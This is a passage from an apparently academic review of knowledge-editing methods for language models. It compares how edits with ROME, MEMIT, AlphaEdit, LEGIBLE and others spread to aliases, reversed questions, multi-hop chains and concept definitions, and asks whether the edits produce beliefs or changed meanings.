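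Zhong and colleagues built 9,218 such cases and used 3,000 of them in their experiments. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact that the edit did not change. Each case had three wordings of the question, and a model passed if it answered at least one correctly. In the table, the unedited models' answers are scored against the original facts.

| Model | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chained question answered | Same, with written reasoning |
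|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, unedited | – | 62.4% | 30.2% | 36.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, ROME | 99.7% | 92.1% | 6.9% | 12.1% |

Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in every chain but answered only 40.5% of the questions, so that score is a fairer standard for the edited model than 100%. Even by that standard, GPT-J lost most of its ability to answer chained questions after editing with ROME or MEMIT. On a second set of questions, based on real changes between 2021 and 2023, GPT-J recalled every fact that MEMIT had edited but answered only 0.3% of the chained questions, down from 34.3% before editing.

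When the model edited with ROME wrote out its reasoning first, its score rose from 7.4% to 19.9% (last column of the table), so it could use some edited facts as premises once it had put them into words. This complicates Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the editing methods are "hard coding" new facts without integrating them.

Their own method, MeLLo, keeps the edits in an external list and has the model split each question into smaller ones, answer each tentatively and check the answer against the list. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions about false edits, roughly the same share as the unedited model had answered about the true facts. It answered 85.9% of the questions about real changes.

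In *RippleCOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) added five worked examples of this kind of reasoning to the prompt. GPT-J then scored 81.7% on questions about false edits and Vicuna-7B scored 87.3%, whereas ROME and MEMIT scored between 9% and 18% in their tests. The five examples came from MQuAKE, which probably helped. With a plain "Imagine that" prompt, GPT-J scored 67.2% but Vicuna scored only 20.6%. On their RippleEdits test, GPT-J scored 26.1% with the plain prompt and 48.4% with ROME. Stating a fact in the prompt therefore does not reliably get every small model to accept its consequences.

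### Reversed questions

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) documents this for facts learned in ordinary training. In one experiment, the models gave reversed statements no higher probability than a random baseline. People also find it harder to recall things backwards than forwards, so the asymmetry alone doesn't show that models lack beliefs.

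Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, looked for the same problem after edits. One edit changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", so the answer to the reversed question, "What is the capital of England?", should change from London to Paris. Some relations have no unique answer in reverse. Kafka wrote many books, so a model that doesn't name *The Trial* when asked what he wrote hasn't made a mistake. Xu and colleagues tested these relations only with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Kafka wrote *The Trial*, and used both open and yes-or-no questions for the rest.

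The current version of their paper includes newer models and the editing method AlphaEdit. After editing with AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3 gave the new answer to 98.45% of the forward questions, but it correctly answered only 0.88% of the open reversed questions and 30.24% of the yes-or-no reversed questions. An in-context method, which puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, scored 97.99%, 51.78% and 76.83% on the same measures. The yes-or-no scores may overstate accuracy, since the right answer was always "yes" and a model that tends to agree would do well.

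For most methods, the probability of the new answer to the reversed question stayed the same or fell after the edit, and the original answer remained about as likely as before. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between forward and reversed questions when they edited definitions of concepts.

More capable models have much less trouble with reversed questions about ordinary facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested, and were easier for nine. So for facts learned in training, models seem to have trouble producing the answer rather than recognizing it. Weight edits appear to have a deeper problem, because LLaMA-3 mostly failed to confirm the reversed statement even when the question supplied it.

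### What has improved since 2023

Newer editing methods do less damage to other facts about the subject. *SUIT* (2025) compares MEMIT, AlphaEdit and its own method, also called SUIT, on 100 RippleEdits edits to popular subjects. After AlphaEdit, the model still got 59.7% of the subject's other facts right, compared with 22.0% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit also scored 100% on aliases, but only 21.0% on logical consequences. It scored 48.2% on chains where the edited fact comes first. All three methods scored 0% on chains where the edited fact comes second.

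*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measures wanted and unwanted changes separately. On RippleEdits, typical methods made an average of 62.53% of the changes that should have followed from an edit, but also disturbed 64.74% of the facts that should have stayed the same. If an edit affects facts it should leave alone about as often as facts it should change, a new answer to a related question is weak evidence that the model inferred it.

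Comparing methods by their RippleEdits scores can also mislead, because each method is scored only on the edits it made successfully. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the improved method succeeded on more edits than the unimproved version, including harder ones, so the two were scored on different questions. On the edits where both succeeded, their scores for logical consequences were identical, though there were only eight or nine such edits per model.

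RippleEdits uses a subject's popularity as a rough sign of how many other facts depend on an edit. Another sign is how general the edited fact is. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) arranges knowledge of biology, economics, history and physics into hierarchies, with broad concepts at the root, subtopics in the middle and specific things at the leaves. It applies AlphaEdit to 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights, using 1 to 10,000 training examples per edit, and tests the results with four-option multiple-choice questions.

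As Luo and colleagues point out, people expect a change to a general claim to affect many specific ones, and a change to a specific claim to stay local. The edited models didn't follow this pattern. Edits at the leaves of the hierarchy could reach almost perfect accuracy within the subject, while edits at the root had the lowest maximum accuracy, even with many examples. Edits also changed neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. This was worst at the higher levels according to the paper's introduction, but at the lower levels according to its results section.

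As more examples were added, accuracy on the edited statement eventually levelled off or fell, while accuracy on the reversed statement stayed high. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had kept knowledge that contradicted the edit. Among failures in open-ended answers, 35% involved changes to neighbouring facts, 30% involved contradictions and 20% involved the old fact persisting, with some overlap between categories. Larger models needed more examples to accept an edit but kept more of their unrelated knowledge. Written reasoning helped edits generalise, though it could also bring old knowledge back.

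Newer weight edits leave more of the surrounding facts intact, and written reasoning lets models use more of what they have been told. Weight edits have improved much less at changing the answers that logically depend on them. The open reversed questions show this most clearly. After weight edits, the newest models that Xu and colleagues tested did no better on these questions than GPT-2 XL, and the best weight-editing result on Qwen-3, a model from 2025, was below 1%. Newer models mostly scored higher on the yes-or-no questions, but their scores were still low. After MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL confirmed 9.75% of the reversed statements and Qwen-3 confirmed 30.55%. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* proposes editing a statement from both ends, since a reversed question may never activate an update tied to the subject's name.

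### Which failures could concern meaning?

Someone can miss a consequence because they don't know a fact, haven't worked out what follows, or use a word differently from everyone else. The four main kinds of test question differ in how much evidence they provide about these explanations.

Testing aliases helps show whether an edit applies to a thing or just to one of its names. If a model gave "Prince" a new sibling but not "Prince Roger Nelson", the edit may have changed the role of the word "Prince" and not the model's beliefs about the man. The high alias scores are some evidence against this, but "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the word "Prince", which may be what triggers the edit. The early trial with "cheese" and "fromage" was a stricter test, and the French word kept its old answer. A good test would use names and descriptions that share no words with the edited name.

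Accepting certain logical consequences is plausibly part of understanding a word. If a person insists that Nicholas is Prince's sibling but that Prince isn't Nicholas's, we would doubt that they understand "sibling". We should be slower to conclude this about an edited model, because the edit was about Prince. If the model still treats "sibling" as symmetric for everyone else, the word has probably kept its meaning and the error is limited to one sentence. RippleEdits doesn't test whether the model does this.

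If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, working out the tower's new country takes knowledge of both word meaning and geography. Anyone who understands "in" will accept that a thing in a city is also in the country that contains the city, but they also need to know that Rome is in Italy. An edited model that answers "France" might have failed at either step, so we can learn little about meaning from that answer alone.

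Chained questions like the one about WALL-E mostly concern facts about the world. A person can understand the name "WALL-E", or even "James Watt", without knowing who employed James Watt. Poor scores on MQuAKE therefore show how widely the model can use an edited fact, which matters for whether the edit produced a belief, but they give no particular reason to think that a word has changed its meaning.

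Reversed questions are more relevant to meaning, especially when they ask for a yes or no. "Paris is the capital of England" and "The capital of England is Paris" make the same claim, so accepting one and rejecting the other suggests a failure to understand at least one of them. Failing to produce "Paris" when asked for England's capital is weaker evidence of this, because people also sometimes recall a fact in only one direction. After editing with AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3 failed to answer "yes" to about 70% of the reversed yes-or-no questions. This is hard to explain as forgetting, because the question contains the answer.

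Even so, this result doesn't favour a changed concept over an incoherent state. If the concept changed, the model's forward sentence should express some other claim, and that claim should show up in the model's other answers. Xu and colleagues didn't look for one.

### When the right consequence is unclear

All these scores assume that the tester knows what should follow from an edit. Hase and colleagues argue in their 2024 critique that often nobody knows this. Suppose the edited fact is that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't settle which. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds.

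The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own. This works well for some cases, but for Obama and Trudeau it isn't clear which world is most similar. Hase and colleagues point out that denying almost any true claim raises the same problem. If the British Prime Minister doesn't live at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places.

The problem affects RippleEdits too. One of its criteria is that giving Prince a new sibling, Nicholas, shouldn't change who Prince's mother is. But under one of its rules for logical consequences, siblings have the same mother, so Prince's mother should become Nicholas's. Both can seem reasonable, since Nicholas might be a half-brother, or the record might be wrong about either man's mother. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of their questions by hand and judged all of them sound, but they checked that the answers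 were of the right type (that a sibling was a person, for example), which wouldn't reveal a conflict like this.

The objection doesn't apply to many test items, however, because their answers follow from the edited fact in every possible world. If Prince has a sibling, so does Prince Roger Nelson, because they are the same man. If Nicholas is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Nicholas's sibling, whoever their mothers are. Reversed statements in yes-or-no form also follow. If Paris is the capital of England, then England has Paris as its capital, whatever has happened to London.

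A chained question has a clear expected answer only if the edit leaves the other facts in the chain unchanged. If James Watt created WALL-E, he may have lived in a different century and never worked in Glasgow. A tester can check for such changes by asking the edited model about each link separately. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-J edited with ROME gave the expected answer for every link in 84.6% of the chains. In those cases, the model had not changed the other facts to fit the edit, but it usually failed to combine them with the edited fact.

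Even in the case of Obama and Trudeau, a tester can fairly require the model to give both men the same nationality, though not specifically "American" or "Canadian". Consequences that are only probable need a different method, because the tester must then decide how far the model's confidence should move.

The objection therefore casts doubt on the exact scores for relation specificity and for logical generalisation, which mixes strict consequences with debatable ones. But it doesn't explain the failures on reversed yes-or-no questions, where only one answer is consistent with the edit.

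## Why do the consequences fail to follow?

Suppose someone asks the model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Which country contains the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" To answer without writing out any reasoning, the model has to get from the Tower to Rome and from Rome to Italy in one pass through its layers. A model can fail to connect these two facts even when it has both. Researchers call each step a hop and call Rome the bridge entity because it connects the two hops.

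The model may also never infer the Eiffel Tower's country from its city. "Eiffel Tower" and "France" often occur together in training text, so a model could store the country as a separate fact. Editing the city would then leave the country unchanged, even in a model that is good at combining facts.

### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how six unedited models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To see what a model had computed by a given layer, they copied the vector at one token into a second prompt that makes the model describe whatever the vector represents. The vector at the end of "the performer of Imagine" yielded the bridge entity, John Lennon, in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, and did so in early layers. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge first appeared at about layer 8 on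 average when the model got the question right, and the final answer (Yoko Ono) appeared at the last token at about layer 17.

A vector goes through the layers only once, in order, so a model that identifies John Lennon at layer 20 can't use the weights in layer 12 that could supply his wife's name.

To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts. They copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, at the same token, and let the computation continue from there. Some choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures. That range is an upper limit on what the technique could achieve in practice, because they counted a success if any of the many layer pairs they tried worked. But the weights never changed, so in those cases the model must already have had what it needed for the second hop.

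He and colleagues looked for the same problem in edited models. They used ROME to write one new fact into GPT-J at layer 5, 10, 15 or 20, and then asked two-hop questions from MQuAKE. Early edits worked better when the question needed the new fact for its first hop. The model answered 28.3% of these questions correctly after an edit at layer 5, and 3.3% after one at layer 20. Late edits worked better when the new fact was needed for the second hop, but even at layer 20 the model answered only 10.0% correctly, compared with 3.9% at layer 5. We would expect this pattern if the model has to recall the first fact before the second.

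He et al. found two other problems. Edits to later layers generalise badly, because rewording a question shifts the subject's key more in deeper layers. After an edit at layer 20, the model gave the new answer to only 31.7% of reworded questions about a first-hop fact, compared with 92.5% after an edit at layer 5. The model also sometimes gives the new object instead of the right answer, such as replying "Rome" to a question about a country. He et al. measured this by deleting the new object from the model's candidate answers. After an edit at layer 5, 29.8% of the answers that were right after the deletion had previously ranked below the new object, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model.

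Their remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers so that a copy is available wherever the model needs it. With copies in six layers, average accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain came from questions where the edited fact was the second hop, on which accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. When the edited fact was the first hop, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

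When the edited fact is the second hop, the right answer is the object the editor wrote in. The six copies also made the model prefer that object to the correct one for 83% of neighbouring subjects, up from about 24% with one copy. A model that produces the new object this readily will get some two-hop questions right by accident. He and colleagues credit the gain to better generalisation and more possible routes between facts. That may well be part of it, but the first-hop questions test inference from the new fact more directly, and results on those didn't improve.

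### A word to say and a thing to reason about

Layer order can't be the only cause. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned each fact and could usually combine them when they reasoned in writing. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance, a failure now known as the two-hop curse.

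Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were stored in random layers, they would be in the right order about half of the time, so order alone would predict an accuracy of around 50%. They also forced the order by training Llama's layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, but accuracy on direct answers stayed at chance.

They suggest instead that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to reach an internal state that makes it output "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. These two representations may be so different that the first can't trigger the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this with experiments in which the lower layers correctly represented the bridge entity, which links the two facts, but the upper layers had mainly learned to turn it into an output.

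Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured the mismatch after edits. Shi edited the model with a form of fine-tuning, training it further on the new statement and six paraphrases. The test used 213 MQuAKE questions in which the first hop is edited and the second is a fact left unchanged. For example, one edit makes Portugal the country where gelato was created, and the question asks for the capital of the country where gelato originated. Shi compared the model's state at the end of the phrase about gelato's country with its state after reading a country's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Portugal".

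At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, the model's internal state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after it. The edited model could nearly always repeat the new fact, but when it read a phrase that should have referred to the new entity, its state usually still resembled the old entity's. For example, when asked for the capital of gelato's country, it answered "Rome". Other errors took the form that He and colleagues describe. After an edit that made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the model gave the official language of her country as "Latvia".

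### Changes that follow the weights

Chained questions are only one kind of consequence. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something that would predict which related answers change after an edit, whatever the logical relation. The gradient of a fact is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that records how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of the fact's answer. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts x and y:

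GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

where q is the question about a fact and a is its answer. A cosine of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles.

The measure makes sense for an edit that adds a small multiple of x's gradient to the model's weights. The probability of y's answer then changes by roughly that multiple times the lengths of the two gradients times their cosine. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the multiple is 0.1, the answer to x becomes more probable by about 0.1 and the answer to y by about 0.06. ROME and MEMIT compute their changes differently, so this is only a rough guide to what they do.

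Qin and colleagues tested both methods on RippleEdits questions with GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. GradSim correlated with how far the edit spread to answers that should change, with a coefficient as high as 0.85. They caution that they have not shown causation. The points on their graphs also form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if there is little relationship within each one.

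After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar, so an update that strengthened one also strengthened the other. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks, and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the gradient for the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In a bilingual model, by contrast, gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese were almost unrelated, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

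Logically, the negated statement shouldn't become more likely after the edit, the answer about language should be "Arabic", and the Chinese sentence should change along with the English one. So an edit seems to affect whatever shares weights with the edited fact, which only sometimes matches what follows from that fact. The answers about DiCaprio are hard to explain as a change in concept, since it is difficult to think of a meaning for "citizen" on which he both is and is not a citizen of Syria. But a model that generally ignores the word "not" would make the same mistake about unedited facts.

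### How well do models chain unedited facts?

The same caution applies to chained questions. If models often fail to combine facts they learned in ordinary training, we can't treat the same failure after an edit as specific to editing.

The cleanest test uses models that were never edited. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies that gave the birthday, university, closest friend and other details of 100,000 invented people. The models could answer about 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that combined two, such as "When was Y's closest friend born?" Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million weights made no difference.

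Karmim and colleagues then added text that stated two-hop facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76% but stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. The models seem to have learned associations for particular people without learning to combine facts in general.

Large models trained on natural text do better, but they still often fail to combine facts without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post, tests models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Gemini 3 Pro (2025) correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 (2025) answered 31% and 7%.

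Balesni and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught the model somebody's favourite programming language and then asked who created that language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly, although it already knew about 65% of the real facts. That is well above chance, so a model can sometimes use a newly trained fact as a premise despite the two-hop curse.

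The fairest way to compare models before and after an edit is to use the same chains for both. Shi does this with the 213 questions, scoring the unedited model against the original facts and the edited models against the new ones. LEGIBLE is Shi's own method, and Shi also tested AlphaEdit and CaKE for comparison. For each edit, CaKE adds practice questions written by another language model to the training data. The last column gives the share of facts with the same relation but a different subject that the model still got right after the edit.

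| First fact in the chain | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Neighbours kept, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fact, unedited model | 54% | 51% | 52% | – |
| New fact, fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| New fact, CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% | 39% |
| New fact, AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | 98% |
| New fact, LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 66% |

The models failed on about half of the chains built from their own knowledge. If failure to chain a fact showed that a model didn't believe it, these models would also fail to believe many true things they had learned in the ordinary way. Someone could accept that and say that models have few beliefs of any kind. But anyone who thinks models do believe ordinary facts can't use failed chains alone to argue that an edit produced something other than a belief.

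Part of the gap of more than 20 points between ordinary facts and fine-tuned ones may come from the comparison itself. Balesni and colleagues warn that a model may have seen the answer to a two-hop question about real things in its training text, in which case it needs no inference. The training text has no such answer for a new, false fact, and any stored answer to the original question makes the model less likely to give the new one.

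AlphaEdit nearly closes the gap only when the question names the subject of the edit. When the edited fact was the second hop, the question described the subject without naming it, and the model correctly answered between 2% and 12% of Shi's questions.

The comparison also explains only some of the errors. It explains missing consequences, such as when a model can't say when somebody's friend was born. It doesn't explain why an edited model still gives Rome as the capital of the country gelato comes from, since that answer follows from the old fact and conflicts with what the model now says about gelato. It also doesn't explain the failures on reversed yes-or-no questions after weight edits, because models recognise reversed statements of ordinary facts fairly well.

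### Do repairs leave the linking facts alone?

We can learn more from these failures by looking at what repairs them. To conclude that the Tower is in Italy, the model needs the fact that Rome is in Italy. If a repair makes the edited model say "Italy" without teaching it anything about Rome and Italy, the model must already have had that fact and failed to combine it with the new one. We would expect this if the model had acquired a belief without working out its consequences. If the words had changed their meaning, the inference from "The Tower is in Rome" to "The Tower is in Italy" would no longer hold for the model, and a repair would have to restore it.

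Some repairs can't be used in this argument because they train the model on the consequences directly. CaKE does this with its practice questions. A related method, self-distillation, does it by having the model write multi-hop questions about the new object and learn from its own answers. If a model trained this way outputs "Italy", it may only have learned one more answer. Neither method helped much on Shi's 213 questions. CaKE did about as well as plain fine-tuning, and self-distillation reached 34% to 38%. Shi reports that CaKE's gains came entirely from questions whose answers appeared in its training text.

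MCircKE, a circuit-based repair, is a mixed case. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) start with a chained question about the original facts, such as who is head of state in Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and a matching question about Lionel Messi. They compare how the model processes the two questions to estimate how much each connection between the model's parts contributes to the answer. They keep the few thousand most important connections, which they call a circuit, and train only the parts of the model in that circuit. The standard version of MCircKE trains those parts only on the edited fact, not on chained questions.

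On GPT-2 Large, this version answered 50.4% of MQuAKE's chained questions, compared with 15.0% for ROME and 35.0% for CaKE. The choice of circuit mattered. In a test on 1,000 cases, accuracy was 67.7% when training was limited to the circuit, 39.3% when it could change the whole model, and 15.1% when it was limited to the same number of randomly chosen connections. Adding CaKE's practice questions to the training data did not improve overall accuracy on GPT-2 Large (47.3%). On Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent model, the lead over ROME was smaller, with MCircKE scoring 46.2% and ROME 39.0%.

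MCircKE doesn't train on the linking facts, but it may change weights that hold them, since the circuit covers the whole chain. The editor also has to know in advance which chain the edit should support. The scores combine questions that require an inference from the new object with questions whose answer is the new object. In Shi's sample from the same benchmark, 241 of 300 two-hop questions had the new object as their answer, and plain fine-tuning already did well on those.

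Shi's diagnostic experiment meets the condition best. Shi took edited models and changed only their state at the end of the bridge phrase, replacing it with the unedited model's state on reading the new entity's name. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the 213 questions, accuracy had been 21–28%. It rose to about 54% on Qwen2.5-7B, 35–45% on Llama-3-8B and 45–51% on Qwen3-8B. The unedited models had scored 51%, 43% and 45% respectively with their own facts. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The edited models could therefore still get from Portugal to Lisbon about as well as one could expect from the unedited models' scores.

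LEGIBLE turns this into a method of editing. It trains the model to minimise

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep), where L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖².

L_LM is the usual training loss on the new statement. In L_read, h(d) is the edited model's state, at a chosen layer, after a description such as "the city of the Eiffel Tower", and e(o) is the unedited model's state at the same layer after "Rome" in "This is about Rome". L_read falls as h(d) and e(o) become more alike. L_keep penalizes changes to the model's states after the same descriptions of three other subjects, and w is the weight on L_read and L_keep.

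The training includes no chained questions and never mentions Italy. Yet, as the table shows, models edited with LEGIBLE chained their new facts more often than unedited models chained the originals (78% against 61% on the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5). When Shi instead pulled the state towards the vector that makes a model output the new entity's name, accuracy was only 22% to 23%. So the improvement depends on the form in which the model stores the fact. LEGIBLE is less delicate than replacing one state, because it adjusts every layer, and it lost about a third of neighbouring facts on Qwen2.5-7B.

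The same treatment also improves inference from unedited facts. Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite true facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, then tested them with second hops not used in training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Unedited facts apparently have a milder form of the same fault. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a comparable repair for small models trained on artificial data. Training them to map each bridge entity to itself was enough to make two-hop inference work, though this adds no information about the consequences.

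These results count against one version of the changed-concept description, in which the edit altered what "Rome" means or what it is for a city to be in a country, because those links still work. The results are weaker evidence about the name "Eiffel Tower". Replacing the model's state overwrites whatever the name had led to, so a defender of the changed-concept description could argue that the replacement supplied the thought that the Tower is in Rome, and that the edited model had never had it. Shi's own account, in which fine-tuning gives the model a word to say, is compatible with that argument. LEGIBLE is a different edit, so it doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that training can connect a new fact to its consequences without teaching those consequences, but not that plain fine-tuning had already produced a belief.

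Written reasoning is a better test of whether the name's meaning has changed, because it doesn't alter the weights or the internal states. Balesni and colleagues' models could write that Russ is married to Hay and then name Hay's birthplace, so they drew the usual inference from their own sentence. If "Eiffel Tower" had acquired a private meaning, we would expect a model not to infer "Italy" even after writing "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". GPT-J edited with ROME did better when it wrote out its reasoning, but it still failed on about four in five of MQuAKE's chained questions.

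## What happens when a definition or a category is edited?

Edits that make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome are meant to change a fact without changing what any word means. Some researchers have instead edited definitions, so that a model says, for example, that a publisher is a very tall building. If any weight edit changes what a word means for a model, an edit to the word's definition should.

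### Giving a word another word's definition

In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built ConceptEdit, a benchmark for such edits. They took their concepts from DBpedia, a public database that arranges categories in a tree, with publishers, banks and law firms all under companies. DBpedia also lists instances of each category, such as Victoria University Press for "publisher", but it has no definitions, so they took short descriptions from Wikidata and checked them by hand. This left 452 concepts with 8,767 instances.

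Each edit gives one concept the definition of another. In the easier "intra" setting, both concepts belong to the same top-level category, so "military person" might get the definition of a jockey, someone who rides horses in races. In the "inter" setting, they belong to different top-level categories, so "military person" might be defined as a place where people live. The edit changes how the model continues "The definition of military person is" but doesn't specify which people or places the term now covers.

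The usual reliability score is a poor guide here because definitions are long. It measures how many tokens of the new definition the model predicts correctly when given all the correct preceding tokens. One edited model scored perfectly on "the period of time when the sun is visible in the sky", but when it generated the definition without being given those tokens, it produced "the period during which organized baseball games are played".

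Wang and colleagues therefore added two measures. For Concept Consistency, the edited model writes a definition and GPT-4 judges whether it is closer to the new definition (1), closer to the old one (−1) or close to neither (0). Instance Change tests how the model applies the word, by asking whether an instance such as Victoria University Press belongs to the category "publisher":

Instance Change = I_before(t ∈ C) − I_after(t ∈ C\*).

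I is 1 if the model classifies the instance t as a member of the concept and 0 otherwise, and C\* is the concept with its new definition. A model scores 1 if it stops classifying Victoria University Press as a publisher and 0 if its answer doesn't change. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat in the intra setting.

| Method | Reliability | Wrote the new definition | Wrote the old definition | Instance Change |
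|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 366 of 452 | 71 of 452 | 0.7% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 202 of 452 | 184 of 452 | 32.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 264 of 452 | 122 of 452 | 30.8% |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 302 of 452 | 139 of 452 | 3.8% |

Fine-tuning was the best method for changing the model's written definition, but it had almost no effect on which things the model counted as instances. ROME was the worst at changing the written definition and had the most effect on instances. Differences in the overall strength of the edits therefore can't explain the results. The model's written definition of a word and its use of that word seem to change separately.

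The pattern was similar on Mistral-7B, where fine-tuning scored 100% on reliability and zero on Instance Change. It didn't hold on GPT-J, where fine-tuning changed slightly more instances than ROME (19.3% against 14.2%). GPT-J also scored −18.1% when the prompt gave the new definition, because it began to accept instances it had rejected before the edit. Wang and colleagues attributed this to instances that GPT-J hadn't initially recognised.

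The test prompt probably lowers the scores somewhat. It opens with two solved examples, the first of which classifies FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, as a "publisher". When the edited word is "publisher", this example contradicts the edit, and for every other word it still demonstrates ordinary classification. But the same prompt preceded every question, so it can't easily explain the difference between fine-tuning and ROME.

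### Losing old members without gaining new ones

If "publisher" has come to mean a very tall building, Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher, and skyscrapers should. Instance Change measures only whether the old members leave the category. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also uses 452 DBpedia concepts but adds questions about new members and about the concept's place in the tree. One of its edits defines "island" as "athlete who plays American football". The table shows what should follow from that edit, and how often LLaMA-2-7B gave the expected answer across all edits in the inter setting.

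| Question, in the case of "island" | Expected answer | ROME | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Saba Island an island? | No | 43.8% | 13.4% |
| Is Adam Bisnowaty, a football player, an island? | Yes | 12.0% | 36.1% |
| Does "island" belong under "species", where DBpedia puts athletes? | Yes | 49.3% | 75.3% |
| Do "island" and "American football player" share a top-level category? | Yes | 32.3% | 94.5% |
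| Is Salyut 6 a space station? | Same as before the edit | 87.6% | 87.3% |

ROME's reliability score in this test was 99.6%. Niu and colleagues' own method, MICE, looks up edits in an external list, like MeLLo, which inspired it, and puts the relevant definitions into the prompt. MICE did best overall, particularly on the questions about categories, but LLaMA still accepted most of the old instances with the new definition in the prompt.

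The first two rows need to be read together, because a model that answers "yes" to everything will fail every question about old instances and pass every question about new ones. Both scores are easier to interpret when converted into how often the model answered "yes". If the model used the word according to its new definition, it would answer "yes" for none of the old instances and all of the new ones. These are the results for the intra setting.

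| Model | Old instances accepted, ROME | New instances accepted, ROME | Old instances accepted, MICE | New instances accepted, MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 75% | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-J | 67% | 58% | 83% | 98% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59% | 19% | 82% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 78% | 94% | 96% |

In this setting, all four models accepted old instances more often than new ones after every weight edit that Niu and colleagues tried, including ROME, fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT. After a MEND edit, GPT-2 XL accepted over 98% of both, which suggests it was answering "yes" to nearly everything. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J accepted new instances more often than old ones with MICE, but they still accepted more than 80% of the old ones.

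The same problem affects the finding that larger models do better on questions about instances. When the prompt contained the new definition, the 7-billion-parameter version of Baichuan2 rejected 4.9% of old instances and accepted 72.8% of new ones. The 13-billion-parameter version rejected 34.3% and accepted 31.0%. The larger model seems more likely to answer "no", not better at using the definition.

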